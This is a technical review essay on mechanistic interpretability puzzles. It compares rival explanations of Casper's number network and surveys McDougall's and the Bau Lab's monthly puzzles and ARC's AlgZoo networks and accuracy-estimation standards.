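Two weeks before the post, Goldstein had tried to test the idea by building a transformer with hand-set weights, described in the hackathon report *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (Goldstein, 2023). The embedding of x stores the row's switch points, and the embedding of y stores y itself. For x = 40 the stored value is 64.5, and the MLP computes y − 64.5, which is negative for y up to 64 and positive from 65. The original hypothesis was incomplete because it also had to distinguish stretches that end at the edge of the grid from stretches that end at another switch. With that distinction added, the transformer reproduced the secret program perfectly.

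That shows a transformer could work this way. To test whether the trained one does, Goldstein fitted a linear probe to each network. The probe is the weighted sum of the activations after attention that best predicts the network's label. It was 85.2% accurate on the trained network and 75.5% accurate on the hand-built one. After a change to how the hand-built network combines x and y, the probe's accuracy on it rose to 84.0%. Goldstein considered that close enough, but became slightly less confident in the hypothesis. The comparison was a weak test, because a probe that used only x could score about 85%.

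Goldstein also added random noise to the stored values of y, and the hand-built network began to make mistakes near the switches, as the trained one does. Some of its errors looked similar to the trained network's and others didn't, and Goldstein called the comparison unscientific.

In the post, Goldstein could not say for certain that the explanation was even partly correct, and remarked that "There's no solution manual for MI". Goldstein added in the comments that the first solution had seemed to be missing things and might have been mostly wrong, although this was probably a minority opinion. The solution to the digit puzzle had been convincing from its first paragraph.

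Casper called the new analysis impressive, offered another $500 to charity for it, and said the two projects had given fairly different accounts of the same process. The first solvers never argued their side in the thread. Hobbhahn exchanged a few emails with Goldstein. Goldstein had permission to share them but passed on only the caveat that Hobbhahn had not spent much time thinking about the post.

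In their write-up, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn suggested that the varying attention shifts the embeddings slightly, much like noise, and that the full network has memorised the shifted versions. They expected a network trained with frozen attention to do almost as well. The results for heads 2 and 4 count somewhat against this because they show that the useful variation is concentrated in two heads, though they don't show that those heads carry y.

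### Why agreement figures cannot choose between them

The first account passed causal scrubbing, so Goldstein reasoned that the method must have failed if that account is wrong and the row-by-row account is right. But the two accounts are more similar than they appear.

Within a single row, a(x) and c(x) are fixed numbers, so the formula with the four lists compares b(y) and d(y) with two cut-offs that belong to that row. If b rises with y and d falls, the network outputs 1 when y is between a lower and an upper limit, both set by x. These limits are Goldstein's switch points. This also fits the neurons, which form an AND gate when one pushes the output towards 1 everywhere, another pushes it towards 0 below the lower limit, and a third pushes it towards 0 above the upper limit. The real lists are more jagged, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn noticed that one of their filters mostly favours large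 values of y.

This tidy version of the AND allows each row only one unbroken run of 1s, so the only pattern it cannot produce is 1-0-1. The secret program has nine 1-0-1 rows (2, 5, 7, 9, 15, 19, 38, 39 and 44). Row 44 is 1 up to y = 63, 0 from 64 to 93, and 1 again from 94. In most of the nine, one of the three stretches is only a few pairs long. With the best single run in every row, the AND would get 41 of the 12,769 pairs wrong, or 0.3%. A perfect version of the first account would therefore score 99.7% against the program, and a perfect version of Goldstein's would score 100%. The published scores for both accounts fall short by much more than 0.3 points, so the difference between 97.4% and 98.7% is not evidence for either one.

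Méloux and colleagues had the same problem even in their tiny XOR network, where rival explanations all had perfect scores. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the matching may be. With flexible enough matching, even networks with random, untrained weights passed more than 80% of the swapping tests. Matching to straight directions or single neurons is much simpler, so neither account of Casper's network is meaningless. But there are about 45 billion ways to choose four neurons from 1,024. Goldstein didn't search them all, but chose the four deliberately with the program in mind, so the 98.7% is weaker evidence than it would be if the four neurons had been named in advance.

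Testing on unfamiliar inputs is one way to distinguish between explanations that agree on familiar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes simplified versions of networks that behaved like the originals on the usual test data but diverged from them on a new kind of data. Casper's network can't be tested on new inputs, because the scores already cover every possible pair. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) identifies interventions as another way to narrow the choice, and choosing between explanations of Casper's network would require them.

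The nine 1-0-1 rows are the obvious place to intervene. In Goldstein's account, the second run of 1s comes from the neurons that push the output towards 1 on the right. Someone could first check which of the nine rows the network gets right, then replace the activations of all those neurons with values from other inputs. If Goldstein is right, the second run in row 44 should turn to 0, while the outputs for the 0-1-0 rows should mostly stay the same. If the AND is the whole mechanism, the nine rows should be affected no more than the others. The result might also fall in between, since the third direction that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn set aside could carry the second run.

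A similar swap would test the claim about attention. One could run the network on the pair (30, 15), which is labelled 0, but give heads 2 and 4 the attention proportions they have for (30, 25), which is labelled 1. If those heads carry the value of y, such swaps should push the answer towards 1, and the reverse swaps should push it towards 0. If the variation is noise that the network has learned to tolerate, the swaps should cause errors in both directions.

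### Interpolation or program

This network seemed to interpolate, labelling each pair by the labels of nearby ones, and Casper expects the same of most real networks. He points to the difficulty of mechanistic interpretability so far, and to neural tangent kernel theory, which describes very wide networks as predicting from similarity to their training examples. He thinks researchers who choose convenient tasks have spread the contrary idea that networks fundamentally do program induction, meaning that training finds a compact program that produces the data.

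If he is right, researchers who look for neat algorithms in large models are often looking for something that isn't there and should expect little progress. There would also be less hope of learning about the world by studying what a model has learned, because even fully understanding a network that interpolates might yield no general knowledge.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't see the missing program as a loss, because they had wanted to know what the network was doing and had worked out most of it. They also didn't expect the original program to improve their predictions of the network's behaviour, but it does, at least for ordinary inputs. The secret program gives the network's answer for 98.6% of pairs, compared with 97.4% for their two thresholds and 91.5% for their four lists. Their account is more useful for predicting things the program can't, such as what happens when somebody changes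 the activations.

In a comment on the LessWrong post, Goldstein questioned whether interpolation and a coherent algorithm are opposites, since the network might run a real algorithm for colouring rows and use interpolation only to find the switch points. This seems right, and it makes the disagreement partly one of degree. "Look up the two limits for x and check whether y lies between them" is also a program, but it stores 226 limits, while Casper's uses about a dozen constants.

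One network is also weak evidence for a claim about networks in general, since what a network learns evidently depends a good deal on the task. Casper deliberately made the rule awkward, and the network received its numbers as unrelated symbols, which favours learning lists over formulas. Casper says the digit network from the same contest developed a coherent solution that was easy to explain. A transformer trained on addition modulo 113, using code that Casper reused for this puzzle, learned a trigonometric algorithm.

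Numbers above 112 can't be used to test whether the network learned the formula, because its embedding table has no trained entries for them as x or y. Goldstein suggested training it for longer, or on all the pairs, to see whether its jagged lists become smooth. Another option is to train a new copy without a block of pairs around a switch, for example y = 10 to 35 in row 30. Rows 26 to 31 all have the same pattern, and their switches move steadily to the right along the curve from step 1. A network that had learned the curve could use the neighbouring rows to place the missing switch near 20.5, while one that fills gaps within each row could put it anywhere in the block.

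## Monthly puzzles that name the task but not the method

In July 2023, Callum McDougall began publishing a small trained network each month, telling solvers what it did and asking them to explain how. Casper's number puzzle, by contrast, gave solvers every label but kept the program secret. McDougall's puzzles accompanied the interpretability chapter of ARENA, an AI safety training course. *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (McDougall, 2023) collects the five puzzles that followed the first, which was about palindromes.

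| Month | Task | Layers | Heads per layer | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Find the first character that has occurred only once so far | 2 | 3 | No |
| September 2023 | Add two numbers | 2 | 3 | No |
| October 2023 | Sort a list | 1 | 2 | No |
| November 2023 | Say whether a running total is negative, zero or positive | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| January 2024 | Find how far a Caesar cipher has shifted the alphabet | 2 | 2 | No |

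Most of these networks have no MLPs, so a solver can do much of the analysis with two tables per attention head, both computed from the weights. The query-key (QK) table gives the scores that determine how strongly each token attends to every other token. The output-value (OV) table gives how much attending to a token adds to each logit.

The August network is about 99% accurate. For the sequence a, b, a, c, b, the correct outputs are a, a, b, b, c, because the second a rules out a and the second b rules out b. Some heads in the first layer attend from a repeated character back to its earlier copy. Heads in the second layer then attend to the repeats and lower the logits of those characters. Other routes through the two layers raise the logits of characters that came early and differ from the current one, since those are more likely to be the answer. McDougall's evidence was a plot of each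 route's effect on each character and a breakdown of which routes contributed most to the correct logit on example sequences.

The second-layer heads also divide the letters among themselves. One handles a and c, another d, e, f and j, and the third b, g, h and i. McDougall might have expected a more even split, and said that the network could have learned a better algorithm in many ways. Andy Arditi and Connor Kissane shared first place.

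To determine whether two digits add up to at least 10, a first-layer head in the addition network ranks the digits in the order 0, 9, 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5 and attends to whichever of the two comes first. If that digit is 5 or more, there is a carry. For example, the head attends to 8 when the digits are 8 and 3, so there is a carry (8 + 3 = 11), but it attends to 1 when they are 8 and 1, so there is no carry (8 + 1 = 9). The rule works for every pair because the ranking puts the more extreme digits first, and the digit that comes first is always extreme enough to determine whether there is a carry.

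The network stores the sum of the two digits as a position on a circle and the carry as a separate direction. By the end of the second layer, only an angle is left. The ten possible answers are evenly spaced around the circle, and the network outputs the one nearest that angle. McDougall found the circle by projecting the residual stream onto the two main directions of the unembedding matrix. He suspected that the network uses trigonometric identities to compute this angle but didn't have time to check. His explanation also leaves out carries that run through several columns. Arditi won again, using Fourier transforms to find the important directions in the weights. There were fewer strong entries than in August, which McDougall blamed on the puzzle's difficulty, and he chose a much easier network for October.

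### Sorting a list

The sorting network takes a shuffled list and a separator, and outputs the sorted list one number at a time. Given 7, 5, 12, 3, it attends from the separator to 3 and outputs 3. From that 3 it attends to 5, the smallest number in the list larger than 3, and copies it to the output. It then attends from 5 to 7, and from 7 to 12. In the QK table, each number's highest scores are for slightly larger numbers. In the OV table, attending to a number mainly raises that number's own logit. One of the two heads covers roughly 28 to 37, and the other covers most of the remaining vocabulary.

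McDougall expected solvers to reverse-engineer this network completely, and the puzzle drew more entries than any earlier one. The best entry came from Vlad K, who noticed that the attention is often wrong when three numbers are close together. If the list contains 10, 11 and 12, the network may attend from 10 more strongly to 12 than to 11, but it still outputs 11.

The OV table explains why. Attending to a number also slightly raises the logits of numbers just below it and slightly lowers those of numbers just above it. Suppose that 55% of the attention goes to 12 and 45% to 11, and that attending fully to a number adds 10 to its own logit, adds 3 to the logit of the number below and takes 2 from the logit of the number above. (These figures are invented.) The logits are then:

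- for 11: 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 3 = 6.15
- for 12: 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 2 = 4.6

So 11 wins, although 12 got more attention. Anyone who looked only at the attention pattern would have predicted a mistake.

The network makes mistakes on lists with large jumps between neighbouring numbers. McDougall picked the numbers in the training lists at random, so large jumps were rare.

The gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted training lists also affect what the network learns. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) retrained this kind of network, with two heads and a 96-dimensional residual stream, on lists of ten numbers from 0 to 50. When the lists were random, the average gap was about 4.7, and the heads first covered overlapping ranges and later split the vocabulary between them, as McDougall's had. The researchers then removed many of the widely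 spaced lists, which reduced the average gap to about 2.2. The network split the vocabulary at first, but by the end of training one head copied numbers while the other lowered the logits of the numbers it attended to. Interpretability researchers had already found heads like the second, called copy-suppression heads, in the language model GPT-2.

Qi and Zhong found another arrangement in a small sorting transformer of their own. Its attention keeps every number larger than the last one produced, and its output weights then favour the smallest of those. In McDougall's network, attention does most of the selection of the smallest number. A solver who knows the task could guess that both networks find the next number up, but would need to examine the weights to tell which part selects it.

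### A running total without an MLP

The November network reads a sequence of integers and classifies the sign of the running total at each position. Its single head attends equally to all the numbers so far, so it computes their mean rather than their sum. The mean is enough because it always has the same sign as the sum. The head writes the mean along a direction in the residual stream that aligns with the logits for "positive" and "negative".

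Without its MLP, the network still gets more than half the answers right. Most of its errors are on means close to zero, which it usually classifies as zero. Some MLP neurons respond when the mean is positive and others when it is negative, and they push the logits strongly to the correct side.

Dan Wilhelm's winning entry showed that the task doesn't need an MLP. *cumsum transformer* describes how Wilhelm removed the MLP from the trained network, rewired what was left, and kept 100% accuracy. The loss went up because the network gave its correct answers with less confidence. McDougall seems to have made the natural assumption that an MLP was necessary, and he wrote that he wouldn't have predicted Wilhelm's result. Wilhelm also designed a separate circuit by hand, with 38 weights and no MLP, whose loss was lower than the original network's.

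This is possible because the smallest mean above zero for a sequence of at most 20 whole numbers is 1/20, or 0.05. Suppose the logit for "positive" is the mean, the logit for "negative" is minus the mean, and the logit for "zero" is always 0.02. The highest logit is then "positive" when the mean is 0.05 or more, "negative" when it is −0.05 or less, and "zero" when it is 0. Choosing the highest logit gives the sharp cut-off that the MLP seemed to provide. The margins are tiny, so a confident answer needs large weights. McDougall trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which may be why it relied on the MLP instead.

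Wilhelm's result applies to the task, not the original network, because rewiring produced a different network. The original network uses its MLP, so an explanation of that network has to include the MLP.

In the last puzzle, the network was given text with every letter shifted along the alphabet by the same number of places, and it had to output that number. The easiest of the three versions used the hundred most common three-letter words in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in proportion to how often they occur there. The next used the same words in equal proportions, and the hardest used ordinary text from the internet. The series ended with this puzzle, and no later post gave the solution.

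### The revival in 2026

David Bau's interpretability group at Northeastern University revived the idea in April 2026. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* credits McDougall's series as the inspiration. Solvers get the weights and a starter notebook. By the end of the month, they submit their own notebook explaining the algorithm, with plots as evidence. The lab published puzzles in April and May, took a break from June to August, and announced a return for September.

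Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) is a puzzle about how two transformers find the largest number in a list. Both have 100% accuracy and no MLPs. The easier one has a single layer and reads numbers from 0 to 9. The harder one has two layers and reads numbers from 0 to 99 as separate digits, so it must combine the tens and the ones.

Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) describe the algorithm of a network that finds the largest of four numbers as "Attend More to Bigger Tokens & Copy", which is an obvious guess for the Bau Lab's easier network. That network has four heads and a residual stream of 64 numbers. An unsigned solver's notes, *April 2026 Puzzle 1(a)*, find the first half of this algorithm in it. On each of 10,000 sampled lists, head 3 attended most to the largest number from the answer position, giving it 99% of its attention on average. The notes plan to test the copying half by checking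 whether attending to a 7 raises the logit for 7, but they don't run this test or ablate head 3. Head 2 may also contribute, since it gives 44% of its attention to the largest number.

### Counting ten symbols in four ways

The May puzzle, Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), is a network of 9,600 parameters that reads ten letters, each from a to j, and outputs the number of distinct letters. It has two layers of four heads each and a residual stream of 32 numbers. It has no MLPs, and its only information about position comes from limiting each token to attending to itself and earlier tokens. Eric Enouen's analysis, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, finds that the network handles the letters in four groups: b alone; f alone; a, d, g and h; and c, e, i and j.

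For example, the input c, a, b, a, h, e, c, a, h, b contains five different letters. A start token comes before the input, and the network gives its output at an answer token after it.

In the first layer, each head passes on one letter from the third group: head 0 handles a, head 1 h, head 2 d and head 3 g. If a head's letter has occurred, every later letter except b and f attends to it and picks up a mark for it. By the ninth position, the residual stream carries marks for a and h. Repeats don't add to the mark, because attention proportions always sum to 1 and the three a's are identical at this stage, so a blend of three a's is the same as one a. The network can therefore count different letters instead of all letters.

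At the answer token, the same four heads, numbered 0 to 3, also pick up i, j, c and e respectively. b attends only to itself or the start token, which keeps it distinct from everything else.

The second layer turns all this into a count:

| Second-layer head | What it uses | Added to the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | b is present, so the head attends to b instead of the start token | 1 |
| 1 | f is absent, so the head falls back on g, d or h | 0 |
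| 2 | The marks for a and h, read from the last letter that isn't b or f (the ninth) | 2 |
| 3 | c and e have weakened the answer token's attention to the start token | 2 |

Head 3 pushes the prediction towards low counts, but this push weakens as more of the letters c, e, i and j appear in the input, so the predicted count rises. When none of them appear, the answer token gives the start token a high attention score of 19.2, and the head copies information from the start token that favours low counts. Each of the four letters partly cancels the signal behind that score, which falls to 11.6 with one letter, 8.9 with two, 6.3 with three and 3.6 with four.

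Adding to the logits can raise a count by exactly one under a simple scheme. The logit for each count k starts at −k²/2, and each different letter adds k to it. After n letters the logit is kn − k²/2, which is highest when k equals n. With two letters, the logits for counts 1, 2 and 3 are 1.5, 2 and 1.5. A third letter changes them to 2.5, 4 and 4.5, so the count with the highest logit moves from 2 to 3. Enouen measured shifts of this general kind, but not this exact formula.

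The main evidence for the four groups comes from ablation. Enouen replaced each second-layer head's output with its average value. Accuracy fell to 0% on inputs containing letters from that head's group but stayed at 100% on other inputs, and the predicted count dropped by about the number of different letters in the group. Enouen also found that forcing second-layer head 2 to attend to the last letter that isn't b or f left accuracy at 100%, while forcing it to attend to the first such letter reduced accuracy to 0.2%. Accuracy also stayed at 100% when Enouen forced the first-layer heads to bring i, j, c and e to the answer token.

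These results are strong and specific to this network's odd division of labour, which nobody could have guessed from the task. The account of f is the least tidy part, because in the first layer f gives 62% of its attention to itself and also picks up some of the marks meant for other letters. The post doesn't include causal scrubbing, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used on the digit network, so it's harder to tell how much of the behaviour the full account explains.

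### Practice or measurement

McDougall said his puzzles were mainly for practice with standard tools, not for new discoveries. At a recorded meeting in March, the Bau Lab (2026) discussed similar aims. The puzzles would teach people the methods and show the lab what students who write in asking to do research can do. One speaker said that nobody ever fully understands a real model, but that the puzzle models are small enough to understand. That is a good reason to use them for teaching, but it also makes success on them weak evidence about networks that weren't chosen for being tractable.

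We can't calculate a success rate from the results either, because McDougall named the winners and a few runners-up but didn't report how many people tried and got stuck. By November he was also posting hints in the series' Slack group during the month to make the puzzles more accessible, and was putting less emphasis on the competition. Some good entries might therefore have relied partly on hints.

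McDougall picked the best entry by his own judgement, so winning meant doing better than that month's other entries, not meeting a fixed standard. The Alignment Research Center proposes a fixed standard. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) describes it as estimating a network's loss without samples, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation.

Training a network does not reveal the mechanism it learns, so the organisers have to work it out just as the solvers do. Someone at the Bau Lab's meeting asked whether the lab would solve its puzzles before releasing them, and got no firm answer.

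## Very small trained networks that resist a full explanation

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to predict AI systems' behavior from their internals, released a collection of very small trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents them as test cases for completely understanding a network. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights), and each learned a named task. As with the monthly puzzles, only the task is public, not the mechanism. ARC did not know the algorithms when it trained the networks and still doesn't know most of them. The largest network its researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put a lot of work into one with 432 parameters but failed to explain it fully.

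The networks come in four families, one per task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 7, 2, 9, 4, the answer is the first position, because only 9 is larger than 7.

### What ARC counts as an explanation

ARC wants an explanation of why a network is accurate to let us estimate its accuracy from its weights. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers.

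An estimate is mechanistic if it never relies on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. Neyman (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, gives an extreme example. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would use 1 for those hundred inputs and the earlier guess for every other input, so it would barely move from 0. Raising it to 1 would require a reason from the network's structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

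A mechanistic estimate doesn't have to be proved. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but 1/10 is the sensible estimate until someone finds a pattern in the digits. ARC allows the same kind of reasoning about weights, because a proof would have to bound every accidental interaction between a network's parts.

ARC grades estimates in two ways, one of which is to compare them with sampling. If a network chooses between ten answers, "10% accurate" counts as a mechanistic estimate, though a terrible one. A good estimate has a mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true accuracy) no larger than sampling would have with the same amount of computation. The average must cover many networks, because a single estimate could be right by luck.

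The other is surprise accounting, which ARC introduced in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It measures, in bits, how surprising a network's behaviour still is once we have the explanation, then adds the surprise in the explanation itself. A coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2 counts as one bit, 1 in 4 as two, and 1 in 2,048 as eleven.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

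| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three times out of four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The last gate is an OR, and the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The 23 bits are 1 for the OR gate, 15 for how the NOT gates match up between the halves, and 7 for how each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other. An explanation that takes fewer bits is unlikely, because the circuit's author chose the top half at random and then made the negated copy, so there is no further pattern to find.

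ARC considers a trained network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. A weakness of this measure is that the number of bits assigned to an observation depends on which alternatives were possible. Noticing the OR gate counts as one bit only if the sole alternative was an AND gate, and there is no agreed way to choose the alternatives.

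### Ten parameters

The networks in the second-largest family are recurrent, which means that they read a sequence one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each. The hidden neurons start at zero. If h is the list of their values and x is the number just read, then:

new h = ReLU(W × h + u × x)

After reading the last number, the network computes its logits as V × h, one for each position. W, u and V are tables of weights. The smallest of the three networks that ARC analyses has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, so W has four weights, u has two and V has four.

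With two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a set of handmade weights that always gets this right. Calling the hidden neurons p and q, the handmade network computes:

- new p = ReLU(−p + q + x)
- new q = ReLU(p − q − x)
- logit for the first position = p − q
- logit for the second position = q − p

On the input (3, 1), the first step gives p = ReLU(3) = 3 and q = ReLU(−3) = 0. The second step gives p = ReLU(−3 + 0 + 1) = 0 and q = ReLU(3 − 0 − 1) = 2. The logits are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, which holds the 1.

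It works for every pair of different numbers. After the first step, p − q equals the first number, whatever its sign. The second step therefore computes ReLU(second − first) and ReLU(first − second), the same pair of subtractions that network B used for XOR.

The trained network is a slightly imperfect version of this and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 random inputs drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. To explain that error rate, ARC's researchers looked at the second logit minus the first, which should be positive when the first number is larger. With the two numbers as axes, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the logit difference is A × (first number) − B × (second number), where A and B are positive and differ from wedge to wedge.

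In four wedges, knowing which of A and B is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. The other two contain the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. There the network is accurate only if A and B are almost the same, and they agree to about 1 part in 2,048. This mismatch tilts the network's dividing line away from the diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges, or 1/2,048 in total. A full turn is 2π radians, so the network is wrong on about 1 input in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 13,000.

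That took a handful of arithmetic operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The surprise adds up as follows:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights (10 bits) and whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size (4 bits)
- 4 bits for checking which of A and B is larger in four wedges
- 22 bits for finding that A and B agree to 1 part in 2,048 in two wedges, at 11 bits each

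The total is 40 bits, and almost nothing about the accuracy is left to explain. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to tune A and B to be nearly equal. ARC has not measured this match, so calling the result "full understanding" depends partly on judgement.

### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four hidden neurons, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. Checking every region separately would still be possible, but each region would add bits to the explanation. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so for long sequences the explanation would soon contain more bits than the weights do.

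Symmetry shortens the explanation. For example, the second-largest of three numbers is the middle one, so reversing every sign leaves the answer in the same position. If a network's weights have a matching symmetry, an analysis of half the inputs also covers the other half, with a few extra bits needed to establish the symmetry. Trained weights are only approximately symmetric, so each use of symmetry also introduces some error.

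ARC produced two estimates of this network's accuracy, using different numbers of symmetries and amounts of computation. Both roughly matched the accuracy measured by sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, but is less sure than it was about the first one. The analysis again led to a better handmade version, which is 99.99% accurate.

### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

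The third network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC's researchers looked for groups of neurons that compute something recognisable. They found that neurons 2 and 4 take almost no input from the other 14. With the neurons rescaled and the weights rounded, the pair follows two simple rules:

- new n2 = ReLU(n2 + n4)
- new n4 = ReLU(x − n2 − n4)

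Let m stand for n2 + n4. Neither neuron can be negative, so the first rule just copies m into neuron 2. The second rule is ReLU(x − m). For any two numbers, ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, since both sides equal a − b when a is larger and 0 when it isn't. Neuron 4 therefore becomes max(x, m) − m. Adding the two neurons gives the new value of m:

new m = m + max(x, m) − m = max(x, m)

Since m starts at 0, it is always the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it.

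Three more neurons build on this pair:

- new n7 = ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)
- new n6 = ReLU(n2 − x)
- new n1 = ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − x)

Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number read one step earlier, because neuron 2 is a step behind. Neuron 1 ignores the number read two steps earlier. Here is what the rules give for the sequence 4, 6, 1, 5:

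| Number read | n2 | n4 | Maximum (n2 + n4) | n7 | n6 | n1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is above zero, so 5 is not the largest number. Neuron 1 is zero, so 5 would be the largest if the 6 were missing. Together, these two values show that 5 is the second-largest.

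ARC's researchers generalised the idea and hand-built a network that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. This network is 99% accurate but needs 22 hidden neurons. The trained network has only 16, so it must do at least part of the task differently.

The analysis stops after five of the sixteen neurons. Most of the other eleven have dense connections that don't separate into small groups, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network. Rounding the weights also introduces errors, which grow as the neurons become more complicated, and ARC does not track them. So ARC has formulas for five neurons but no estimate of the network's accuracy that can compete with sampling.

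Sampling is hard to beat on a network this small. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications. A hundred runs estimate the accuracy to within about 2 percentage points, and ten thousand to within about 0.2. ARC has posed an open challenge to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over the altered networks. ARC says success would be a major research breakthrough.

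### Later attempts

Two readers attempted the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. A weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far accounts for 99.2% of the variation in their activity, though closer to 95% for some subsets. The sum's coefficients depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. The reader only partly understood how the network's weights produce this pattern, and had not looked at most of the other neurons.

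The second reader, Keane, went further and found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the sequence, and that the output weights convert its angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller correction encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Ablating almost any neuron badly damaged the network's accuracy, so an explanation could leave out little.

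Keane also found that the network becomes 100% accurate if every input except the two largest is set to zero. This makes the mechanism easier to see, but it removes the interference from the other eight inputs, which seems to cause the network's mistakes. That may be why the network's accuracy with all ten inputs is so hard to estimate.

In reply, Keane was asked to use the account to estimate the accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step. Once the positions of the two largest numbers are known, this reduces the network to ordinary linear algebra. The follow-up described the resulting matrices but did not estimate the accuracy, and Keane wasn't sure it was quite what the challenge required. On 12 November 2026, the Alignment Research Center's list of posts included no announcement of a solution.

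### A stricter bar than the contests'

ARC's partial account of the 432-parameter network might have done well in a contest, because it includes exact formulas for several neurons and a working handmade network. Casper and the Bau Lab both ask for a mechanism and evidence for it, which solvers usually supply by ablating or swapping activations. They don't require solvers to predict the network's accuracy before measuring it.

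An ablation score is a kind of sampling by ARC's standard. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn learned from causal scrubbing that their account of the digit network was mostly right on the images they had, but they couldn't deduce from that account which labels would change, or why.

Surprise accounting is more lenient than the contests in that a lookup table counts as an explanation if nothing with a lower total exists. If Casper's number network stored only a list of switch points and no formula, that list could be a complete explanation, and the asterisk would be unnecessary.

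The main argument for the strict bar concerns rare failures. Neyman imagines a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 1 in 10^18, too rare to observe by sampling. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results. A description of the mechanism would help only if it were exact enough to justify multiplying the probabilities.

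In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) adds that without knowing why a network works, nobody can tell which changes in its inputs would make it stop working. He hopes that explanations of a model's behaviour in training will predict its behaviour elsewhere. The plan assumes that every such behaviour has a good explanation and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He thinks the first assumption is very likely true and the second is less likely than not. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

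One objection to ARC's test is that it demands more than understanding requires. A person can understand how McDougall's sorting network picks the next number without being able to calculate how often it fails on widely spaced lists. Passing the test also might not help a person understand the network. Neyman expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, so that only an algorithm could use it. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability".

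Others doubt that complete understanding is a sensible goal. A commenter on *An ambitious vision for interpretability* argues that AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any human could hold in mind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains that it has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now works on more immediate problems with measurable results.

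The objection seems right about the word "understanding", and people have learned a fair amount about the 432-parameter network despite ARC's failure on it. But the objection doesn't help with large models, where the details that a readable account leaves out may be the ones that matter. It also can't fully explain the failure, since Keane and ARC's researchers were still missing large parts of the mechanism by any standard.

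### Starting from random weights

ARC has since turned to untrained networks with random weights. It hopes that methods for these networks can later be adapted to follow each step of training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output from its weights. The method describes the distribution of activations in one layer by its averages, its correlations and some corrections to a bell curve, then calculates the same description for the next layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It gets worse as networks become deeper.

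To find better estimation methods, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest starts with random networks because good estimates for trained ones are hard to design "even for tiny models", according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). ARC allows any method, including sampling, and encourages entrants to use language models.

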